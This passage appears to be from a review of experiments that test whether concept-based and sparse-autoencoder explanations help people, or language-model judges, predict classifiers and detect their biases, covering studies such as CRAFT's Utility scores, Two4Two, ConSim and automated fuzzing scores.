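The gains look much larger when the explanation stays on the screen. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 24 people with concepts from several methods, including Cockatiel, which extracts concepts from text classifiers with NMF, and their own method, ECO-Concept. Participants first classified beer reviews and news articles unaided. Then they saw how much each concept contributed to each class and predicted the model's answer. On beer reviews, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 96.7% with Cockatiel and 98.3% with ECO-Concept, a difference of one answer between the two methods, since there were 20 reviews with three answers each. On news articles, it rose from 70.8% to 83.3% with Cockatiel and 86.7% with ECO-Concept.

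A participant could get these results by picking the class with the largest contributions. So the study shows that people can read the explanations, but not whether they could predict the model's answer to a new text without an explanation.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment with image classifiers, some years before Colin's studies of recognition. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed about 720 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and several attention checks. They objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always made predictions without explanations first and with them second, so practice alone might have improved their scores. In the new experiment, each person took part in only one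 condition:

1. The participant studies five images, each with the classifier's prediction and, in most groups, an explanation.
2. They predict the classifier's answer for seven new images, without explanations. They can still look back at the five training images, so the test doesn't depend on memory.
3. They do both steps twice more, for a total of 15 training images and 21 predictions.

The baseline group trained on images and predictions alone. A control group also got heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier and marked whatever tends to catch the human eye. If any colourful overlay made people pay closer attention, this group would improve too. Six other groups got heatmaps from attribution methods, which mark the pixels that mattered to a prediction.

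Colin and colleagues ran the experiment in three scenarios. In the first, they tested whether explanations reveal a bias, using a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, they tested whether people can learn a strategy from a classifier that sorts leaves into two plant families. The families don't differ reliably in shape, so people had to notice details such as veins and edges. In the third, they tested whether explanations help people understand errors, using a classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The classifiers in the husky and fox scenarios were again wrong on half of the images.

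The Utility score compares people trained with explanations to people trained without them:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who trained on K images with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who trained on the same images without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. Colin and colleagues define the overall score as the area under the curve of Utility-K, but their published figures match a simpler calculation, the average accuracy over the three sessions divided by the baseline's average.

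Fel and colleagues later put ACE and CRAFT through the same test, with 22 to 32 people in each group. In the husky scenario, people trained with CRAFT were right 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the time in the three sessions, and the baseline group 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. CRAFT's score is therefore

(90.6 + 97.3 + 95.5) / (55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9) = 283.4 / 184.8 = 1.53

The table gives the Utility scores, with average accuracy in brackets. Grad-CAM is the heatmap method that did best with the huskies.

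| Training material | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (baseline) | 1.00 (61.6%) | 1.00 (75.2%) | 1.00 (59.9%) |
| Uninformative heatmaps (control) | 0.95 (58.6%) | 1.02 (76.7%) | 0.94 (56.1%) |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 1.34 (82.5%) | 1.10 (82.6%) | 0.90 (53.7%) |
| ACE | 1.15 (71.0%) | 1.05 (78.6%) | 0.78 (47.0%) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 (84.8%) | 1.12 (84.6%) | 0.88 (52.8%) |
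| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 (94.5%) | 1.15 (86.1%) | 0.87 (52.2%) |

The control group did about as well as the baseline, so an overlay by itself doesn't help.

Scores from different scenarios aren't directly comparable because the maximum score depends on the baseline. Perfect predictions would score 1.62 with the huskies and 1.33 with the leaves. CRAFT added 33 of a possible 38 percentage points with the huskies and 11 of a possible 25 with the leaves.

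With the leaves, CRAFT scored only about one point higher than the best heatmap method, SmoothGrad, which reached 85.0%. With roughly 650 answers per group, the standard error of that difference is about two points, so the difference is too small to show that either method is better. ACE did no better than the weakest heatmap method with the leaves. Even with the huskies, ACE's score of 1.15 only matched that of a heatmap method that Colin and colleagues couldn't distinguish statistically from no explanation.

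### Why concepts helped with the background but not the foxes

The husky classifier follows an easily stated rule based on the background. Once people realise this, they can apply the rule to any new photograph, because everyone can recognise snow. They are unlikely to guess it unaided, since the question seems to be about the animal. After only five training images, people with CRAFT were right 90.6% of the time, while people without explanations did little better than chance.

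Concepts and heatmaps seem to have contributed different things. People predicted the classifier about equally well with Grad-CAM heatmaps alone (82.5% accuracy) and CRAFT's concepts alone (84.8%), but they reached 94.5% with both. A heatmap shows which parts of an image affect the classifier's answer, and a concept gives examples of what it responds to there. This is the best evidence so far that extracted concepts can improve people's predictions, though it comes from a single classifier with a crude bias. Colin and colleagues mention another study, with artificial images, in which concepts didn't help people identify the features behind a biased classifier's answers.

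The foxes were difficult for every method. Before CRAFT existed, Colin and colleagues suggested that heatmaps failed there because they leave out the "what". A heatmap can mark a fox's ear without showing whether the ear's shape, size or colour matters. To test this, they compared the marked regions of the two classes using an automated score that tracks human judgments of similarity. The scores were 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes but only 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies. They concluded that heatmaps may stop helping once the regions look too alike.

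The leaves don't fit this account so well. Integrated Gradients, one of the heatmap methods, significantly improved people's predictions there even though its similarity score was 0.411, slightly above any score for the foxes. Colin and colleagues also found that the methods that failed were no less faithful to the classifier, meaning that the pixels they marked mattered no less to its output. Faithfulness was a poor predictor of Utility in general.

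On the foxes, ACE and both versions of CRAFT scored below the baseline, even though CRAFT's developers designed it to supply the missing "what". A likely reason is that a concept supplies only part of the "what". From a set of crops showing fox ears, people can learn that ears matter, but they still have to work out which property of the ears the classifier uses to separate the two species. If images of both species contain the same concepts in different amounts, people would have to estimate those amounts by eye. The classifier may also have misclassified the images for many different reasons, and 15 examples may be too few to learn them. Nobody has tested these possibilities separately.

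The concepts may even have made people's predictions worse. People shown ACE's concepts were right 47% of the time, which is 13 points below the baseline and about chance. Perhaps they stopped looking for patterns themselves and relied on a concept that didn't help. However, the groups in this comparison weren't recruited together.

### CRAFT's developers ran the test

All four people who designed the Utility test are also among CRAFT's developers. They knew which scenarios suited heatmaps and which didn't, and they decided how to present ACE, the rival method. Their results for the baseline and control groups are identical to those in the earlier paper, down to the decimal, so they evidently reused the old data and recruited new people only for the concept groups. The entry requirements had changed too. Ordinary workers needed 5,000 completed jobs instead of 10,000. (They also report 84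 participants for the huskies, but the three groups add up to 76.)

Colin and colleagues had intended the test to work this way, so that others could add a method for about $50 per scenario without paying for the old groups again. But this means a difference between methods may partly be a difference between participants. That probably doesn't explain the husky result, because more attentive workers should have raised ACE's score too, and ACE ended up 23 points behind CRAFT. Fel and colleagues also reported that CRAFT failed on the foxes. It is reasonable to believe that CRAFT helped with the huskies, but not to rely on the exact figure of 1.53.

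A fairer comparison would recruit new participants for every group. *VisionLogic* (2025) did this for the huskies, with 25 people in the baseline group, 40 with ACE and 35 with CRAFT. It also showed all explanations as boxes on the image, so that differences in presentation would matter less. But this comparison, too, was run by developers with a competing method.

### How many concepts can a person use?

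An explanation with one important concept, such as snow, is easy to apply. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines longer lists. Its concepts came from a predefined vocabulary, with entries such as "bed" and "sink", so the study is about how many concepts people can handle, not how to extract them. It had 125 participants in four groups.

People in three of the groups ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph of a scene. The interface added up weights for the ticked concepts to score each of four classes, such as "bedroom", and the class with the highest score counted as the prediction. The fourth group saw ten example images for a class instead of concepts.

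| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed a larger share of the concepts that were present. Their predictions were only 3 to 5 points better than with example images, a very small difference given standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. Ramaswamy and colleagues had selected photographs for which correct ticks always led to the model's answer, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. All the errors in the concept groups came from wrong or missing ticks, even though people had the explanation in front of them and the computer did the sums.

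Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on people's preferences. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% wanted 64. Accuracy was flat between 8 and 32, so the experiment doesn't identify a number of concepts at which accuracy drops sharply. People can probably use far fewer concepts when they have to remember the weights and combine them in their heads. Arora and colleagues cite a study in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

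CRAFT extracts 25 concepts in its experiments but ranks them by importance, so users can focus on the first few. Selecting which concepts to show matters far more with an SAE. The Qwen SAEs have 50 or 100 features active on a single token, which is more than most of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants wanted for a whole image.

### No comparable test for SAE features

As of 2026, no published study appears to measure whether people predict a model better after seeing its SAE features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) comes closest. It presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining text classifiers. The example classifier sorts news articles into four topics. Its SAE has 6,144 features, with 8 active on each token, and SAEfarer helps users choose among the features. For instance, a user can ask which features go with science articles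 that the classifier mistakes for business news.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability explored the classifier for 30 minutes each. They gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good", and found the rankings helpful. But they couldn't interpret some features, and couldn't easily reproduce the behaviour of others with their own sentences. This was partly because the tool showed only a few words around each activation, while the rest of the article could also affect the activation. One participant thought the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool.

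Kerrigan and colleagues didn't ask the students to predict the classifier's answers and had no comparison group without SAE features. Given Hase and Bansal's result on ratings, a good usability score doesn't show that the features would help students make those predictions. Using language models in place of people would be much cheaper, and Poché and colleagues have done so for extracted concepts. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanations and solve the classification task themselves.

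## Do concepts help people find a classifier's biases?

In the husky scenario, participants only had to predict the classifier's answers. Someone checking a classifier before it is deployed has a harder job, because they must identify which image properties it relies on, including ones nobody suspected.

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations such as extracted concepts help people find a classifier's biases better than just looking at images next to the model's answers. They preregistered their hypotheses, statistical tests and rules for excluding participants before collecting any data.

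### Peekies and Stretchies

It is hard to know for certain what a classifier relies on in real photographs. Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem with Two4Two, a program that draws two made-up animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Both have four blocks for the spine and four for the legs, and one pair of legs can slide along the body. This pair is shifted inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leg position goes up to 0.52 for Peekies and starts at 0.48 for Stretchies, so between these values the legs don't show which animal it is. The program also controls the animal's posture and position, the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the colours of the animal and background (both from red to blue).

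The researchers planted two biases in the training images:

- **Shape.** Clear Peekies have mostly cube-like blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones. Near the boundary the shape is random, so it adds nothing to what the legs already reveal.
- **Colour.** When the legs are ambiguous, Peekies tend to be blue and Stretchies red. Away from the boundary, colour gradually becomes random. A classifier gains by using colour, but people will struggle to see the bias because it affects so few images.

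Background and posture vary independently of the animal.

A classifier may not learn every bias in its training images. To measure what this one had learned, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute of an image, kept the rest the same, and compared the classifier's outputs. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in output changes explained by a linear fit to the attribute changes.

| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | Median change in output | R² |
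|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Posture: turning | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

Turning or bending the animal flips almost as many of the classifier's answers as changing its shape, but in no consistent direction. Sixt and colleagues therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. Calling posture irrelevant is debatable, since it does affect the classifier's answers.

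### Three ways to show the same classifier

The researchers randomly assigned 240 online participants to three groups of 80. Everyone saw 50 images in ten rows of five. All the images concerned the same classifier, which classified 96.7% of test images correctly.

- **Grid (the baseline).** Random images appeared in five columns sorted by the classifier's output, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy.
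- **Counterfactuals.** Each row showed one animal changing gradually so that the classifier moved from one answer to the other. The classifier turns an image into a list of features z and computes its output as wᵀz + b. Adding αw to z changes the output by exactly αwᵀw. Because the network is invertible, the researchers could run it backwards from the altered features to get the altered image.
- **Concepts.** The researchers factorised the activations of a middle layer into ten directions and kept the five whose amounts correlated best with the output. Participants saw example images for each concept, with the concept's region highlighted.

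Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and wrote a sentence to justify each choice. They received a £0.40 bonus for every correct answer. Two annotators read the sentences and excluded people who had pasted the same text everywhere or badly misunderstood the task. This left 71 people with the grid, 62 with counterfactuals and 59 with concepts.

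In an earlier study with the grid alone, 86% of the 43 valid participants recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% recognised that colour did, which confirmed that there was room for improvement.

### Worse than guessing

These are the percentages of people who answered correctly in the main study:

| Attribute | Right answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
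| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals and the grid didn't differ significantly overall (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to find, but they misled some people about the background, because its tint shifted slightly as the animals changed. Of the 21 people who mentioned this shift, 12 took it as a sign that the background mattered.

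The concept group did far worse than the grid group (p < 0.001). Random guessing would have scored 50%, and answering "relevant" every time would have scored 60%. The concept group still averages 32% without the posture question, where the verdict is debatable.

People who had learned nothing from the concepts should have scored near 50%, but participants scored 32%, so the concepts misled them. The background and posture were irrelevant, yet 81% of participants called the background relevant and 68% called posture relevant. Only 46% said the same of the legs and 32% of colour and shape, which were relevant.

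Their written answers suggest how this happened. People often expected the highlighting to cover a relevant attribute completely and consistently. One participant reasoned that if the legs mattered, the system would have highlighted only the legs and spine, whereas "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". The same expectation could explain the mistakes about the background. The layer behind the highlights divides the image into just 8 by 8 cells, so a highlight on an animal can easily spill over its edges, and anyone who takes it literally will conclude that the background matters. This is a guess, since Sixt and colleagues analysed mistakes about the background only for the counterfactual group.

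### The concepts, the display or the extraction?

Sixt and colleagues had predicted that concepts would do worse than the grid, and they designed Two4Two to be hard for methods that highlight regions. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a highlight on the animal can't show which of them matters. One participant wrote that it "could be because of color, shape or rotation". Highlights also don't convey leg position well, because it is a relationship between the legs and the spine. The researchers argue that a method that fails on Two4Two would probably also fail on photographs with overlapping attributes. For example, the same pixels in a face carry information about both race and gender.

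A concept could still have got around this limitation if its example images had all shown blue animals that differed in everything else, because people might then have noticed the colour. The concepts in this study probably didn't isolate a feature that well. Their correlations with the output ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so even the best accounted for only about 12% of the output's variation.

The extraction method had two disadvantages. NMF's ban on negative numbers tends to make its concepts recognisable, but the network's activations can be negative, so the researchers used a factorisation that allows negative numbers. Factorisation also aims to reconstruct activations regardless of how much they affect the classifier's answer. Changing the background moved the classifier's final features slightly more than changing the animal's colour did (60 against 54 on the researchers' measure). If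 the same is true in the middle layer, representing the background would help reconstruction at least as much as representing the colour.

Two4Two would have made it easy to check the concepts by recolouring an animal and seeing which concept's amount changed. Sixt and colleagues report no such check, so it isn't clear whether any of the five concepts tracked colour. The study is strong evidence against these concepts shown in this way, but only weak evidence against concept extraction in general.

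The concept group was also at a disadvantage because its images weren't arranged by the classifier's output. The researchers had considered labelling rows "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy", but because the correlations were so weak, the "more Peeky" rows would have contained some Stretchies. Anyone who can extract concepts from a classifier can also look at its output, so a fairer test would compare the grid alone with the grid plus concepts.

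The grid also has a weakness, because it shows which attributes correlate with the classifier's output, not which ones influence it. With the grid, 93% of people correctly called shape relevant, although the classifier relied on it only a little. They would probably have seen a similar pattern if the classifier had ignored shape, because clear Peekies have cube-like blocks anyway. In this study, every attribute that correlated with the class also influenced the classifier, so the study couldn't test whether the grid leads people to call a correlated attribute relevant when the classifier ignores it.

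### Why the huskies came out differently

The result seems to contradict CRAFT's Utility score of 1.53 in the husky scenario, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

The husky classifier's bias occupies its own part of the image, has an everyday name and accounts for most of the classifier's answers, whereas the colour bias in Two4Two shares its pixels with other attributes, and changing the colour flips only 7% of answers. Müller and Klausing (2026) similarly note in *When more precision is worse* that earlier studies that succeeded in detecting bias typically used features that fit in a small image patch, which makes it easy to see both what the model used and that it shouldn't have used it.

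The tasks also differ in that one rule is enough to predict the husky classifier, while the Two4Two participants had to judge every attribute and lost points for suspecting the wrong ones. Most of the concept group wrongly blamed the background, which would have been correct for the husky classifier.

The husky baseline was weaker than the one in Two4Two. People without explanations saw at most 15 images with the classifier's answers, while the baseline group in Two4Two saw 50, sorted by the classifier's certainty. If the photographs of huskies and wolves were sorted the same way, people might well notice the snow without concepts. No published study appears to have tried this, so part of CRAFT's advantage may come from the weaker baseline.

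The display format may matter even when the bias and the task stay the same. When *VisionLogic* repeated the husky test with every explanation shown as boxes, CRAFT's advantage disappeared. The table gives the average accuracy in each study.

| Training material | Fel and colleagues | *VisionLogic* |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 68.2% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 68.7% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 60.5% |
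| VisionLogic's own method | – | 85.3% |

In the repeat, neither ACE nor CRAFT differed significantly from no explanation. The baseline and ACE figures are fairly close across the two studies, so different participants are unlikely to explain CRAFT's drop of 34 points. CRAFT may have done worse because boxes replaced the crops and heatmaps that had shown people what each concept was. But VisionLogic's own method did well with the same boxes, so boxes can reveal this bias if they mark the right regions. VisionLogic, which presents a rival method, may also have run CRAFT with settings that didn't suit it. Until an independent team repeats the test with both displays, CRAFT's success with the huskies is much less certain than the original score suggests.

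### Confirming a suspicion

People do better when they already know which bias to look for. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained one image classifier on pictures where only certain classes had a thick black border, so the border became a clue, and another on pictures that all had the border. Cropping out the border lowered the first classifier's output by 31% on average and the second's by 0.3%.

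The researchers told 125 people about the border and asked whether it had affected each of 14 predictions. Each person saw one type of explanation. The concept group saw the four most relevant neurons for each prediction, with heatmaps, example images and a short text label. This group was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 63.7% for Grad-CAM heatmaps and 51.7% for Integrated Gradients. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, although it did barely better than guessing. The concept group found its explanations the least clear.

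This task is much easier than Two4Two. Participants had only one possible bias to consider, and the explanation stayed on the screen while they answered. Software wrote the labels and the researchers edited some of them, so a label that mentioned a border would nearly have revealed the answer. The study also had no group that saw only images and predictions, the baseline that beat concepts in Two4Two. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the border in advance may have affected the results. The title of *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises the same concern about biases that nobody has named beforehand.

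### Seeing a bias without minding it

Even when concepts show a bias, people may not treat it as a fault. Müller and Klausing showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous" by a simulated classifier. Each photograph appeared beside five concept images that supposedly activated the classifier in a similar way. If all five repeated the photograph's background, this implied that the classifier was using it. The researchers varied whether the concept images matched the photograph in four respects, and participants rated the classifier's work from 0 to 100.

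| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the classifier higher for tracking relevant features, but they didn't rate it lower for using the background. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred repeated ones. When the distance varied, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They had seen a warning in an instruction video that a classifier whose concept images are too similar might fail on new scenes.

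Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question, whether the images agreed on what matters for danger, and ignored the rest. The ratings don't show whether participants noticed the repeated backgrounds, and novices judging a simulated classifier may behave differently from engineers checking a real one. But these backgrounds were nearly identical, while real concept images might share only something like sunny weather, which is easier to miss.

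People may find biases more easily when they are asked about spurious features directly. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), crowd workers look for spurious features by comparing what a neuron responds to with a description of the object class. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants first read about wolves and snow, and then mark concepts that don't focus on the right object. Neither task requires people to work out from the display which attributes the classifier relies on, which is the step where the Two4Two participants failed.

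There seems to be no controlled human study of whether SAE features help people find biases in image models, but *BlueGlass* (2025) used them to find a possible bias. It trained an SAE on the object detector Grounding DINO and inspected the inputs that activated each feature most strongly. One feature responded to hands, and the detector sometimes reported a knife or a phone in a hand when the object was unclear or missing. Hands are a plausible shortcut for detecting these objects, but without a comparison group it isn't clear that the SAE was needed. People might have found the same problem by looking through the detector's false reports of knives.

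*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) leaves people out, on the grounds that human inspection doesn't scale. Its method flags a feature as spurious if a vision transformer relies on it to recognize a class but the feature rarely appears with that class in images pooled from three datasets. This rule can miss a bias that all three datasets share. For example, if their basketball pictures nearly always include jerseys, the method will treat jerseys as a legitimate reason for the label.

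Human studies are expensive. Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilot studies and spent about £5,000 in total, and they estimate that comparing one more method with the grid would cost about £1,400. Separating the effect of the concepts from that of the display would take several such comparisons.

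## Can a language model stand in for the human judge?

Large dictionaries have too many entries for people to judge. Klindt and colleagues report that Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study of 767 neurons cost about $12,000. At that price, testing all 34 million features of the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost over $500 million. Researchers therefore use language models as judges. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the model.

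### From a description to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, and then scored the descriptions automatically. Other researchers adopted the procedure for SAE features:

1. Collect texts on which the feature is strongly active and record its activation on every token.
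2. Show some of these texts and activations to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of the feature.
3. Show the description and some new texts, without activations, to a language model acting as the simulator. It predicts the activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted activations p and real activations a over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

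Here ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a feature is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The test texts are "we won't stop here" and "the bus stop closed", with each word as one token. The real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0. If the explainer writes "the word 'stop'", the simulator might predict 10 for both stops and 0 for everything else. Then ā = 1, p̄ = 2.5, and

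r = 60 / √(56 × 150) ≈ 0.65

A description that mentioned the negation could score 1, but so could the incomplete description if the second text didn't contain "stop". Test sets often combine texts that strongly activate the feature with random texts, few of which will mention a bus stop, so a description that is too broad can score very well.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may be clear but the description bad. OpenAI found that even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

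Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that need less. In detection, which the benchmark suite SAEBench also uses, the judge reads the description and says whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge says whether they fit the description. Both can be scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. If the judge accepts all ten texts with "don't stop" but also two of ten others because they mention bus stops, the score is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

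### ConSim: predicting a classifier with a language model

These scores measure how well a description predicts a feature. Poché and colleagues' ConSim measures how well concepts help a language model predict a classifier's answers, which is the task people did with CRAFT. The classifiers sort short biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. The language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment, takes the place of the participant:

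1. It reads a description of the task and the concepts that matter to each class. The simplest way of presenting a concept is to list the five words that activate it most strongly.
2. In some conditions, it also studies example texts with the classifier's answers, with or without the concepts behind each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without explanations.

There are two baselines. In one, the model gets the same prompt without any concepts. In the other, the explanation uses individual neurons instead of extracted concepts. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 experiments with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They ranked the methods by how many of the others each one beat in head-to-head comparisons:

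| Rank | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | NMF |
| 2 (tied) | SAE; ICA, which looks for statistically independent directions |
| 4 | Individual neurons |
| 5 | None |
| 6 | PCA, which looks for the directions of greatest variation |
| 7 | SVD, a close relative of PCA |

NMF also came first when two Gemini models replaced GPT-4o-mini, although individual neurons then did about as well as the SAE. The ranking counts wins but ignores their size, and it varies between datasets. On one set of film reviews, the prompt without concepts came second and the SAE fifth. The researchers could only test NMF on classifiers they had retrained to have non-negative activations, and individual neurons beat it on one of these. Poché and colleagues say they didn't use the latest SAE designs, so they probably underestimate SAEs.

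A more serious problem is that GPT-4o-mini can do the classification itself. When the prompt gave the real class names, concepts made no detectable difference. They helped clearly only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". Some of that gain may come from recovering the hidden names rather than from learning about the classifier. Without concepts or examples, GPT-4o-mini can't match the classes to professions. If the words for Class_0 include "surgery" and "patient", it can infer that the class is surgeons and then classify the biographies as before. A test restricted to texts that the classifier gets wrong would better separate the two explanations.

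Poché and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4o-mini with people. They cite earlier evidence that language models and human participants tend to give similar results, but acknowledge having "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking. All three language models give the same winner, but they may also rely on the same shortcut.

ConSim also says that, as far as its authors know, nobody had applied simulatability to concept-based explanations before. This overlooks the experiments with huskies, leaves and foxes in the CRAFT paper, which ConSim cites.

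### Agreement with people

There is some direct evidence that language models and people agree on single features. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave both the same intruder test. Each question had four short texts that activated a feature about equally strongly and one intruder that didn't activate it. The test doesn't use a description of the feature, so a bad explainer can't lower the score.

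Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy across features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which was mostly lower. This is good agreement, although two experts who designed the test aren't typical users. A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time, and its correlation with the human scores was 0.64.

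For images, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced people with DreamSim, a model that measures how similar two images look. They kept the task in which people choose between two new photographs after seeing strongly and weakly activating references. For each photograph q, let D(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The probability of a correct choice is then

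p = σ(α(D(q⁺) − D(q⁻)))

where q⁺ is the strongly activating photograph, q⁻ is the weakly activating one, and σ converts any number into a probability. The researchers fitted α, the only free parameter, on 5% of the neurons that people had already judged. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

This score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the most one could expect is 0.82, given the limited number of human judgments per neuron. To test the score's predictions, they picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, and showed them to 236 people. People did better on the high-scoring neurons than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

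This is the strongest check on any automated judge here, because the predictions came before the human data. However, a measure that reproduces people's scores also reproduces the weaknesses of their task, such as its use of extreme photographs. The check covered neurons, not dictionary elements. When Zimmermann and colleagues applied the measure to two kinds of SAE, they found no systematic improvement over the original layer, whereas people had found CRAFT's dictionary elements easier than neurons. The dictionaries differed, so these results don't necessarily conflict, but nobody has checked the measure against people on SAE features.

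### High scores without the description

A judge can also do well without relying on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a flaw in the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. In activating texts, the software marks only the strongly active tokens. In other texts, it marks random tokens, and it bases their number on all the active tokens, including weak ones. For GPT-2, non-activating texts therefore get more marks on average (3.6) than activating texts (1.9).

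A simple rule that counts marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models scored 0.838. The rule requires knowing how many marks the non-activating texts have, but a version without this information still scored higher than the language models on 500 new features, 0.902 to 0.844.

The language models don't seem to have relied on the flaw. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. So the published scores aren't necessarily inflated, and Chen doesn't claim published rankings are wrong. But a score of 0.838 isn't impressive by itself if counting marks scores higher.

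A more useful baseline is the judge's score when it is given descriptions of the wrong features. Chen tried this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. The test used newly cut texts that lacked the positional clues of the old ones. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so Jev must have used the descriptions.

### Random networks score well too

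Even when the judge relies on the description, the feature may not reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters, which can't predict text. As a control, they replaced each token's input to the trained models with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

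Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider in the smaller models, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer models found a clear difference. The result therefore doesn't hold for every model, but it does for the larger ones tested, where automated scoring is most needed.

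One explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature that is active only on "dog" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained networks it spread more widely in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random networks it tended to stay on one or a few tokens. The fuzzing score doesn't capture this difference, because a good description of "dog" scores as high as a good description of sarcasm.

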